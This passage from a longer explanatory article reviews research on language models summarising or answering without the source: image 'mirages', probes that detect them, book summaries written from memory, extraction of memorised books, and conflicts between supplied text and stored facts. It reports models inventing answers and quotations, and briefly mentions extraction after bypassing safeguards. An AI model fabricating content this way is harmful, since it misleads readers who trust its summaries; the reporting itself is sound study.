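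Every compulsory field can easily include an option not to answer. This worked for GPT-5.5 but not for the open models, even when Usman used software that forces a model's output to fit the form and made that option one of the permitted values. Five open models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two of them used it a total of twelve times for how controversial the post was, after inventing answers to everything else.

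The design of the surrounding software can therefore matter as much as the model when producing summaries. If a program has a compulsory field for a report's "main cause", many models are likely to fill it in whether or not they received the report.

### Is a mirage different from a hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage is different from a hallucination. In their usage, a hallucination is an invented detail in a task that the model has otherwise understood, such as a false citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model wrongly assumes that it has been given an image and builds the rest of its answer on that mistake. They add that a mirage need not contain anything false. The model may give the right diagnosis with sound reasoning, but base both on an X-ray that does not exist.

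However, Maynez and colleagues counted even true statements in a summary as hallucinations if the source did not support them. A correct diagnosis made without the X-ray lacks support in the same way, so by that standard a mirage is one kind of hallucination, even when it is correct. Anthropic's June card likewise uses "factual hallucination" for an error about the world and "situational hallucination" for a response to an attachment that was never there.

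A model can also invent details about missing material while acknowledging that it is missing. GPT-5.5 described a customer as frustrated and, in the same form, noted that no quotation was available. The sentiment was made up, but the response was not a mirage as Asadi and colleagues define it, because it acknowledged the gap.

The distinction matters in practice because someone who checks a response against the facts can find and correct a false citation, but will miss a mirage that happens to be right. Catching a mirage requires knowing what the model received. Correcting the details of a wrong mirage achieves little, because the model should not have described the image at all.

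### Looking for mirages inside the network

A model that can give a normal-looking answer without using an image might do so even when the image is there, and nobody could tell from the answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

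To get examples of answers that did and did not depend on the image, they first gave each model the same questions with and without the images. If the two answers agreed and had similar wording, they labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like. If the model said without the image that it could not answer, they labelled the answer given with the image as not mirage-like.

A probe might learn which topics tend to produce mirages instead of detecting the behaviour itself, so Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in four ways. They then trained probes on pairs of answers to different wordings of the same question about the same image, so that little but the behaviour differed. In some cases a slight rewording switched the model being tested between the two behaviours, which may help to explain why Willison found no pattern in the links that GPT-4 refused.

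On individual benchmarks, probes that read the main stream of activity through the network's layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe was right 68% of the time and the classifier 67%. Another type of probe, which read the difference between a model's activity with and without the image, was right 71% to 97% of the time, but it had an advantage because the labels depended on what the model did without the image.

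The internal activity therefore carries some information about the behaviour, but it is less certain what the probes detect. If an answer stays the same when the image is removed, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed what the question already suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues accept that their labels are only a stand-in for real mirages and that their evidence is correlational.

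They also propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question without using any visual information. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. Cleaning up the questions in a benchmark would help with the first kind but not the second.

Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little information and nearly all seem to require the scan. They measured how the wording of a question changed the probability that Ovis gave to the correct answer. The wording raised that probability on average in MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it in VQA-RAD. Mirages on VQA-RAD are therefore hard to explain as good guesses from the text.

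Another of their results fits the proposal less well. If the other benchmarks mixed the two kinds together, separating the questions that seem to need an image from those that do not should have made the probes more accurate, but their accuracy stayed at 58% to 61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that a model may not need the image for a question that seems to a person to need it. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the model's internal activity and observing whether the answer changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with the names Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin.

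## Summaries of well-known books written from memory

A model may have a stored copy of a famous novel, so a summary it writes without being given the book could be quite accurate. It has no such copy when it describes an X-ray that nobody sent. Three studies since early 2025 have measured how good summaries from memory are. Two of them compared these with summaries written from the full text, and both found cases in which the summaries from memory scored higher.

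### Fifty books and six models

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models for very detailed plot summaries of fifty famous books, from the *Iliad* to *A Game of Thrones*. The models had neither the texts nor internet access. Two were commercial, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, and four were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model summarised each book five times, because its answers vary between runs, for a total of 1,500 summaries.

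He took his reference summaries from SparkNotes, a website of study guides. All six models then served as judges. Each compared a summary with the SparkNotes version and scored it from 1 to 10, without being told which model had written the summary. A 5 meant the summary covered about half of the core elements, and a 7 meant it had all the major events and characters but simplified the subplots.

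Gemini 2.0 averaged 7.9 and GPT-4o-mini 7.5. The weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both averaged 5.9. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, 7.46. Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the models have stored knowledge of these books but on average write mediocre summaries, with omissions, confused situations and invented details.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. Mistral 7B gave an average of 8.8, while Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini each gave 5.4. This 3.4-point gap between judges is larger than the 2.0-point gap between the best and worst writers, so the ranking of the models is more informative than their scores.

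A summary with a serious error can also get a middling score. Gemini 2.0 gave 5 out of 10 to Llama's summary of *Brave New World*, although it described the ending as completely fabricated. The summary made John the leader of a tribe, when he kills himself at the end of the novel, and had Bernard return to conformity, when he is exiled. Gemini also listed as an error that the summary called Bernard an Alpha-Plus, although that is his caste in the novel. The judges had instructions to ignore outside knowledge and compare only the two summaries, so a model could lose marks for a true detail that SparkNotes left out.

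Older automatic measures would have missed most of this. BERTScore, which compares two texts by how similar their words are in meaning, was close to 0.9 for every model and did not correlate significantly with the judges' scores. A summary with the wrong ending can still score highly because it has the right names and setting, and most of the right vocabulary.

### A novel confused with its adaptation

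The scores varied most for *The Man in the High Castle*, Philip K. Dick's novel about a world in which Germany and Japan won the Second World War. They ranged from almost nothing to almost full marks. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the worst summary. Its main character was "Franklod Farnsworth", an amateur scientist who invents a time machine, and it ended with a reflection on how history can change and how many realities there are. Neither Farnsworth nor a time machine appears in the novel. Llama 3.1 8B, as judge, gave the summary 1 out of 10.

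Coronado-Blázquez's prompt ruled out film and television versions, but he thinks the model was clearly using the Amazon series based on the novel. It may have been, since the Nazis in the series build a machine for travelling to parallel worlds, which the model could have garbled into a time machine. But Farnsworth is not in the series either, so invention explains the summary about as well.

The judge's comments show a clearer trace of the series. Llama criticised the summary for leaving out the film *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, which characters in the story are trying to find. In the novel this is a banned book, and the television series changed it to a film. The judge also referred to a "Frank Childan", apparently combining two of Dick's characters, Robert Childan and Frank Frink. A study guide to the novel is unlikely to contain either mistake, so Llama probably got them from its own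 weights, despite the instruction to ignore outside knowledge. The score of 1 still looks fair, but a model judge can confuse a book with its adaptation, just as the model that wrote the summary can.

### Memory against the full text

In 2026 Fu and colleagues, including Coronado-Blázquez, added a comparison in which they gave the models the books. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 public-domain classics, mostly from his list. Both models accept about a million tokens, enough even for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which takes up nearly 600,000.

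Each model wrote five summaries of every book from memory and five with the full text in its context. A model judge then compared each summary from memory with each full-text summary, which gave 25 pairs per book. A pair scored 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the full-text summary was, and 0 if they were equal, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25. Both models served as judges, and the team repeated everything at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random.

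Having the text usually helped. The average over the 25 books was negative for both models, both judges and both temperatures, and many individual books scored below −20. Four books broke the pattern:

- For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries scored between 19 and 25, so memory won nearly every comparison.
- *Ulysses* had a positive score in most settings, though the score changed a lot with the temperature.
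- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

Fu and colleagues conclude that models sometimes summarise a book better from memory than from the text. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they suggest that recall avoids models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a very long input. Length cannot explain the result for *Hamlet*, which has only about 30,000 words. They also note that poetry and plays did relatively well from memory, but GPT-4.1's totals for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* ranged from −3 to −25, so that model did better with the text. The problem therefore seems to lie in how Gemini summarised these two works when it had the text.

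Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025) found a stronger effect in *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching*. Their paper is mainly about a method for training small summarisation models, but in an appendix they tested whether larger models had memorised the test material. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B either the full document or only its title and year. The documents came from BookSum, which contains famous books with human-written summaries, and ScriptBase, which pairs film scripts with Wikipedia's plot summaries.

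They scored the results with ROUGE-L, among other measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and a human reference summary, allowing other words in between. It divides the length of that series by the length of each summary and combines the two fractions into one score, here out of 100.

| Model and material | Title and year only | Text supplied |
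|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, books | 36.31 | 27.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, books | 31.71 | 11.81 |
| GPT-4o, film scripts | 41.85 | 38.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film scripts | 24.35 | 13.68 |

Summaries written from the title and year scored better in all four cases, and also on the paper's other measures, which include BERTScore. Saxena and colleagues infer that the models probably relied on memorised content and were poor at processing very long inputs.

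### Does remembering really beat reading?

Much of the gap for books may come from books that exceeded the models' input limit. Saxena and colleagues ran the models with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but the average BookSum book has about 139,000 and the longest has 642,000, so the "full text" of many books must have been incomplete. The film scripts average only about 36,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's advantage from the title and year was 2.9 points for scripts, compared with 8.4 for books.

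Llama did badly even with scripts that fitted in its context window. When given the text, it often produced incoherent or repetitive passages copied from the source. A little extra training on the task raised its score for supplied books from 11.81 to 28.06, so much of its deficit came from poor handling of long documents. Llama scored higher, at 31.71, when given only the title and year, but that comparison is with a model that summarised supplied text very poorly.

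A different weakness of Fu and colleagues' comparison is that it did not measure accuracy. They asked the judge which summary was "more complete" and had events or characters that the other lacked. The judge had neither the book nor a reference summary to check against. If a model working from memory added a duel that Dumas never wrote, the judge could count the duel as an event missing from the full-text summary, unless its own stored knowledge of the book let it detect the error. Invented events are more likely in summaries written from memory, so this flaw would tend to favour those summaries.

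The prompt also told the judge to choose the summary with more information "at the end". Fu and colleagues presumably meant "overall", but a judge might take it as an instruction to compare the endings. A summary that broke off early would lose on either reading. The team found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, though Gemini had not reached its output limit. They suspect that Gemini tends to work through a supplied text chapter by chapter, and this poem has a hundred cantos.

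Each summary is used in five of the 25 comparisons, so one broken-off summary can move a book's total from −25 to −15. If all five break off, the total can reach 25 even if the parts Gemini did summarise were excellent. The result for Dante's poem reflects a failure to finish, so it is weak evidence that Gemini summarises the poem better from memory than from the text. Someone who wanted the plot might still have been better off with the summary from memory.

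The order of the summaries may also have affected the results, because the one from memory always came first in the judge's prompt. Model judges sometimes favour an answer for its position, and running each comparison in both orders would have revealed this. Position cannot explain the overall result, since the summaries shown second won on average, but it may have helped the summaries from memory in close cases. GPT-4.1 consistently judged the summaries from memory more favourably than Gemini did, whichever model had written them. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries for the four unusual books themselves and generally agreed with the judges, so the judgements of completeness were probably not far wrong.

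Even the full-text condition did not separate reading from memory. The prompt omitted the title and author and instructed the model not to use prior knowledge of the book. But a novel in which Jonathan Harker travels to Count Dracula's castle is easy to recognise, and nobody can tell from the summary whether the model followed the instruction. A model given the text can use both the text and its memory, so the usual advantage of the full text shows what the text adds to memory. That may be less than what the model could do by reading alone. When the summary written from memory was better, the model with the text had at least as much information and must have used it badly.

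Researchers can make a text harder to recognise by changing the names. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test based on film subtitles, swaps the names of two characters in one experiment. A separate experiment, on a sample of 50 films without swapped names, compared what models wrote from the subtitles alone with what they wrote from the title and year alone. All five models were better at identifying the genre from the title and year, by 2.5 to 11.0 points. For detailed accounts of the plot, subtitles helped some models more than others. This difference makes sense, because nearly everything written about a film mentions its genre, and much less of it describes the plot scene by scene.

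### When the reference summary is also in the weights

ROUGE-L gives a summary a higher score when it uses the same words in the same order as the reference, which causes problems when the reference is well known. Suppose a reference says that "two men kill the Count with knives just before sunset". A summary that says "two men kill the Count with knives just after sunrise" shares eight of its ten words in the same order, so it scores 80, even though the time of day is wrong. A summary that described the death correctly in different words would score much lower.

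A model trained on study guides therefore has an advantage in the title-and-year condition, because it can produce the kind of text the reference came from. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) traced BookSum's reference summaries to popular websites such as CliffNotes and GradeSaver in *BooookScore*. When they gave GPT-4 the opening words of several of these summaries, it supplied the rest. ScriptBase's references come from Wikipedia, which is also standard training material, and the SparkNotes summaries that Coronado-Blázquez used are equally public. So a high score from memory may mean that the model recalls the reference summary, whether or not it knows the book.

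*Attention Flows* (2026) provides some evidence that models do not usually recite Wikipedia when they summarise well-known books. It collected 5,400 summaries of 150 novels from nine models. Half came from prompts that included the full text and half from prompts with only the title and author. All the prompts asked for a summary of "the above story", so the second half also tested how models respond when the text is missing. The summaries overlapped only marginally with the Wikipedia summaries of the same books. But a model can learn from a summary which events to include, and in what order, without repeating its sentences.

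### The book itself or writing about it

A good summary from memory could come from a stored copy of the book or from the many descriptions of it. Research on extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text, shows which books a model has stored word for word.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open models. They supplied 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the test, continuing through the whole book. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% has about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row. Cooper and colleagues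 counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised nearly all of *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

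Whether a model has memorised a book depends on more than the book's fame. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, but two models of similar size from other companies had memorised 4% and 6%. None of the models had memorised any significant part of Graham Greene's *The Third Man*. A model could still summarise its plot, because so many people have written about the film.

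The low figures are minimums. Llama's figure for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when Cooper and colleagues supplied 800 tokens before each passage. A model may therefore store text that it can reproduce only with a long reminder, and a title alone provides almost no reminder.

Commercial models can also store whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on thirteen books, in some cases after bypassing the models' safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby*, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Most other combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less. GPT-4.1, one of the two models that Fu and colleagues used, reproduced a passage of *Frankenstein* with 474 matching words before refusing to continue. Its weights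 therefore store at least part of the novel, but the test doesn't show how much more they store because the model stopped there.

Where the wording did not match, the models' text often still had the right plot elements, themes and character names. GPT-4.1 produced nothing from *A Game of Thrones* that Ahmed and colleagues could count as a copy, but it wrote a scene in which the same knight faces the same creatures in the same frozen forest. The researchers looked at only a few such passages and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them, but a model can evidently retain what happens in a book without being able to reproduce its wording.

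*NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026) found something similar with questions about a literary text. A model judge marked 44.1% of answers correct for a model without the text, but it gave no verdict on 45 of the 104 answers, so the percentage seems to be based on the other 59. The model also had to support each answer with quotations. No answer had fully verbatim quotations, and twelve combined real fragments with altered wording. Readers who trusted the quotations would have been misled even where the answer was right.

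Results for Phi 4, one of the six models Coronado-Blázquez tested, suggest that a model can write a mediocre plot summary mostly from what other people have written about a book. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole books still in copyright, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on one such book, they could extract only famous quotations that are widely available online. Many of Coronado-Blázquez's fifty books are in copyright, yet Phi 4's average score was no lower than that of Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data included a large collection of pirated books. This is far from proof, because Phi 4 is the larger model and its average includes older books that may have been in its training data in full.

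Even if a model has stored a copy of a book, it may not use that copy to write a summary. A model recites a novel by predicting each passage from the one before. To summarise the novel from its title alone, the model has to produce the main events without going through the text, and descriptions of the book already present the events this way. None of the extraction experiments tested which source a summary came from. Researchers could find out by asking about details that differ between a book and its adaptations or study guides, as with *The Man in the High Castle*.

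### Obscure and recent books

Coronado-Blázquez, Saxena and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all used famous works, and Fu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to lesser-known ones. Other evidence suggests that models' recall is much worse for less famous books. *OWL* (2025) asked models to identify the book a passage came from and to fill in missing character names. The models did well on titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but were almost never right about some less prominent works.

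The extraction studies checked their methods on books published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, whose text the models should not have stored. Ahmed and colleagues found that none of four commercial models could continue even the opening of *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel from July 2025. The models also failed with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel old enough to be in their training data. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books from 2025 and could extract only standard copyright notices and popular quotations.

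A model asked to summarise such a book from memory has to guess, as it did with the unpublished nitrate report, though it may know the author's earlier work and any publicity from before the cutoff.

Researchers who study summarisation moved to new books to avoid testing models on books or study guides they had memorised. Chang and colleagues bought 100 books published within the previous year and found no summaries of them online, only reviews that avoided giving away the plot. *FABLES* (2024) used 26 books from 2023 and 2024. Hired readers, who had already read the books for pleasure, checked 3,158 claims in models' summaries and found that Claude 3 Opus was the most faithful of the models tested. This approach requires new books for every generation of models.

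Researchers can also keep the old books and remove the questions that models can answer from memory. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, based on the novels' encyclopedia pages and passages from the books. They then had four leading models answer without the books and deleted every question that any of them got right. This step removed most of the questions, and after other checks 1,124 remained. The deletions show that the models together knew a lot about novels with encyclopedia entries, though probably no single model could have answered all the deleted questions, and some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

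On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7% without the book. That figure is low by design, like the scores on the image questions that Asadi and colleagues filtered, so the results with the book are more informative. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models scored above 64.8% with the whole novel in context. These models, or closely related ones, sometimes did better from memory in the study by Fu and colleagues. They can evidently find and use details in a very long text, including details they could not recall, at least when a question specifies what to look for.

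If models relied heavily on memory even when given the text, they should do worse on books that were not in their training data. An older test, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), found only a small difference. It gave models whole novels and asked them to judge pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, or 55.1% excluding classics. It scored 56.7% on books from 2023, which might have been in its training data, and 53.5% on books from 2024, which probably were not.

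## How stored facts affect answers when the text is supplied

GPT-4o's similar scores on old and new novels are only a rough guide to how much it relies on memory, because the books differ in other ways too. A stricter test is to give a model the same material twice with only the names changed, as *SynthWorlds* did with a miniature encyclopedia.

### Two worlds with the same facts

The team started from Wikidata, a public database that holds facts in the form "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". They took a connected network of about 161,000 facts and had a language model invent a new name for every person, place and organisation. The new names suit the type of thing they refer to and are consistent with each other. Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates shift by 39 years, which preserves their order and the time between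 them.

A model then wrote 6,290 short articles about the invented world, and the team converted each one into a real-world version by putting the original names back. They started with the invented world because the model had no stored facts about it to add, whereas it might have mentioned Vienna in an article about Austria. Finally, the team told a model that each article described something real under a false name, and deleted every article whose subject it guessed.

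The two collections therefore match almost sentence for sentence. Stored facts about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton help with one collection but not with the other, where his name is changed to Caleb Ardent. General knowledge helps equally with both, because words such as "university" and "oxygen" keep their meanings and a parent's parent is still a grandparent.

In one task, models answer 1,200 multi-hop questions, each combining two to four facts from different articles. For example, to answer "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?", a model must find his birthplace, Vancouver, and then the person it was named after, George Vancouver. In the invented version, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

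In the other task, page navigation, the model starts on one article and has to reach another by clicking links in at most 30 steps. On the way from Hinton to Reynolds, a model that has stored the fact that both men are Canadian can use it to pick out a link to the University of Toronto as promising, but it has no such hint when the names are invented.

The knowledge advantage gap is the model's score with real names minus its score with invented ones. For navigation, the score is the percentage of targets the model reaches. For the questions, it is an F1 score, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "George Vancouver" and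 the model writes "Captain George Vancouver", precision is two thirds, recall is 1, and the F1 score is 80 out of 100.

### What the documents change

The table shows the F1 scores of GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on the multi-hop questions.

| What the model had | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Articles from a single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
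| Articles from repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Ten articles, including all the necessary ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

When given only the question, the model scored 21.6 with the original names and 0.2 with the invented ones, a gap of 21.4 points. The score of 0.2 confirms that the invented names hide the facts, so the gap measures how much the model's stored facts add to its score on these questions.

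A single search raised the scores with both real and invented names but widened the gap between them. Part of the gap arose in the search itself, where the top five results contained 56.1% of the necessary articles when the names were real and only 45.0% when they were invented. The search system also uses a language model to index the articles. With real names, GPT-5-mini could also use its stored knowledge to fill in a fact that the search had missed. When it could search again after each step of reasoning, it found more of the necessary articles and the gap fell to 16.2 points.

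When the team gave the models all the necessary articles, the advantage of real names disappeared. The other three models in this comparison also did better with invented names, by 4.9 to 10.3 points. *SynthWorlds* attributes this to stored facts distracting the models from the text. The scoring may also contribute because, unlike the invented Altheon Metronis, a real person or place often has several names, and a model that knows them may not use the one in the article.

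The abstract describes a "persistent" gap that extra knowledge reduces but does not eliminate. For the questions, that is true only when the model has to find the articles itself.

The gap between real and invented names did persist in page navigation. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links on each page, it reached 50.8% of its targets with real names and 19.8% with invented ones, a gap of 31.0 points. When it could also see the full text, it reached 52.3% and 30.6%, a gap of 21.7 points. The text added 10.8 points with invented names and 1.5 with real ones, where the model had already stored much of the pages' content.

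That does not mean GPT-5-mini reasons worse about invented things. With real names, it can also use what it already knows about pages it has not opened, so it has more information than it does with invented ones. While navigating to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini brought in at least one such outside name in 48% of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35% when it could read the pages.

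Other researchers have since changed names while leaving the relevant text in place, with more mixed results. *MemoReason* (2026) used 400 questions whose correct answers stayed the same when the documents were fictionalised. The score of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, fell from 58.3% to 53.7% when every name and number was invented. Changing only the names lowered its score by 3.8 points, while changing only the numbers and dates made no clear difference. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed.

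*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models recognise insincere politeness, renamed the characters in 170 scenes. Four of the five models then scored 3.5 to 9.7 points lower, though they still had the dialogue and the plot. Outside knowledge can affect the interpretation of a character's motives more than the following of a chain of stated facts, and a model that recognises a story may already know who is scheming. But when *STAGE* (2026) hid the names in questions about 151 screenplays, scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two other models fell only slightly, and the drops could have been due to chance.

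### When the text contradicts what the model learned

In all these tests with real names, stored facts and the supplied text mostly agree. A knowledge conflict occurs when they disagree, and researchers usually create one by substitution. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War and supplied a passage saying that the US had declared war on Germany in April 1917. The model answered "Germany". They then changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again. The model still answered "Germany", although the text now supported only "Taiwan".

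They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured its reliance on memory with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the substitute to 60 and a different answer to the remaining 20. Its ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The ratio leaves out the last group, which was often large in these experiments, so a low ratio does not mean that the model answered accurately from the passage.

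When the supplied passage had been altered, a model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. These models were small by today's standards, and Longpre and colleagues had trained them on many of the test questions, where they repeated the original answer most often. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced this repetition to a negligible level, so it was not a fixed limit of such models.

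Three years later, general-purpose chat models had almost the opposite problem. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, asked six models questions and kept only the facts each one got right. They then supplied a text and asked again. If the model knows that the Earth is spherical, a text can support this, contradict it ("the earth is flat"), add something irrelevant ("the earth orbits around the sun") or complement it. A complementary text might say that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question would be what shape his birth planet is.

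The prompt told the models to combine the text with their own knowledge. When the two conflicted, few models apart from OpenAI's o1-preview kept their own answer in more than 10% of cases. Irrelevant texts had a similar effect, which is harder to explain as reasonable deference to the user. On one set of questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, although it had already shown that it knew every answer. When the instructions made it state its own knowledge first, the figure fell to 0.5%, so the presence of a text had kept it from using facts that were still in its weights.

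Complementary texts also led to errors. Cheng and colleagues checked 200 questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without a text but got wrong with a helpful one. In 93.5% of them, the model had relied only on the text and the answer options, sometimes writing that it lacked information.

### When models follow the text and when they follow memory

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models with 450 questions, mostly about films and books. Each question came after one false sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). In another version, the model first answered without the sentence and was then told that a new source disagreed. 100 of the questions were also run with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often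 each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subject | After its own answer, famous subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

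Instructions made the largest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models did so practically every time. Most were less likely to follow the document after they had already given an answer, especially about famous subjects. Cheng and colleagues also found that models were more likely to stick to popular facts.

Many of these questions involved no real conflict with stored knowledge, because GPT-5.5 initially answered only 62% correctly and Claude 52%. But both models also deferred on questions they had answered correctly. In a version that reminded them of their earlier answer within a single message, GPT-5.5 switched on 98% of these questions and Claude on 93%.

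Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models of 2021 resisted altered text because substitution leaves a passage that no longer quite makes sense, whereas models accept fluent, coherent text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that coherence does help. They gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Replacing the bare claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text. But most of the models Jeripity Venkata tested accepted his false sentences almost every time, even without a supporting passage. The way developers now train chat models is probably a larger part of the explanation.

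Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after that training, and found that it made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory and Ministral 3 Instruct rely on it more. Larger models tended to rely on memory more than small ones, partly because the small ones lacked the relevant facts. Some could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no remembered answer to use instead of a false claim about an author.

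The wording of the question could matter more than any of these factors. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed its reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells before the question raised how often one small model followed the supplied text from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in many other models. A score from a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence of how much a model generally relies on the text.

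Even clear instructions don't always stop a model's stored knowledge from affecting its answers. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) wrote passages that contradicted a model's stored knowledge either plausibly or absurdly. For a model that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible passage attributed them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy out a sentence. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its stored knowledge.

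Jeripity Venkata's models followed the same kind of instruction almost perfectly, but each of his documents was a single sentence that stated the answer directly. Sun and colleagues' questions often required paraphrase or inference, and summaries usually require both. These steps give stored beliefs more chances to interfere.

When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. A model can therefore rely too much on memory in one task and too little in another.

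The same bias affects model judges. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that said toothache was treatable at home and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. A model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o had to check whether the response matched the reference answer, "Yes". GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, which was true but irrelevant to whether the two answers matched.

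According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whether a fact changes over time or is in dispute predicts whether a model will resist the supplied text better than the fact's popularity does. This is unfortunate, because changeable facts are the ones for which people most need to supply an up-to-date document. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but his questions were mostly about fixed facts, such as a work's director or author.

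### A summary closer to common opinion

Most of these experiments use short questions with one correct answer. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) applied substitution to summarisation by replacing names that a model could supply from its own weights. Opinions are harder to replace than names, so the evidence about them is more anecdotal.

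In an influential example from May 2024, Gerben Wierda, who writes about IT strategy and architecture, found that ChatGPT's summary of one of his own texts reflected common opinion on the subject more than what he had written. *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* (Werdmuller, 2024) quotes his conclusion that ChatGPT "shortens" a text rather than summarising it.

Shortening a text and drifting towards common opinion are different faults, but either could have made Wierda sound conventional. Even an original article spends much of its length on things that most people in the field accept, so a model could have made him sound conventional just by cutting his unusual points. In that case, stored knowledge may have played no part. But if the summary added common views that were absent from his text, they came from the model's weights.

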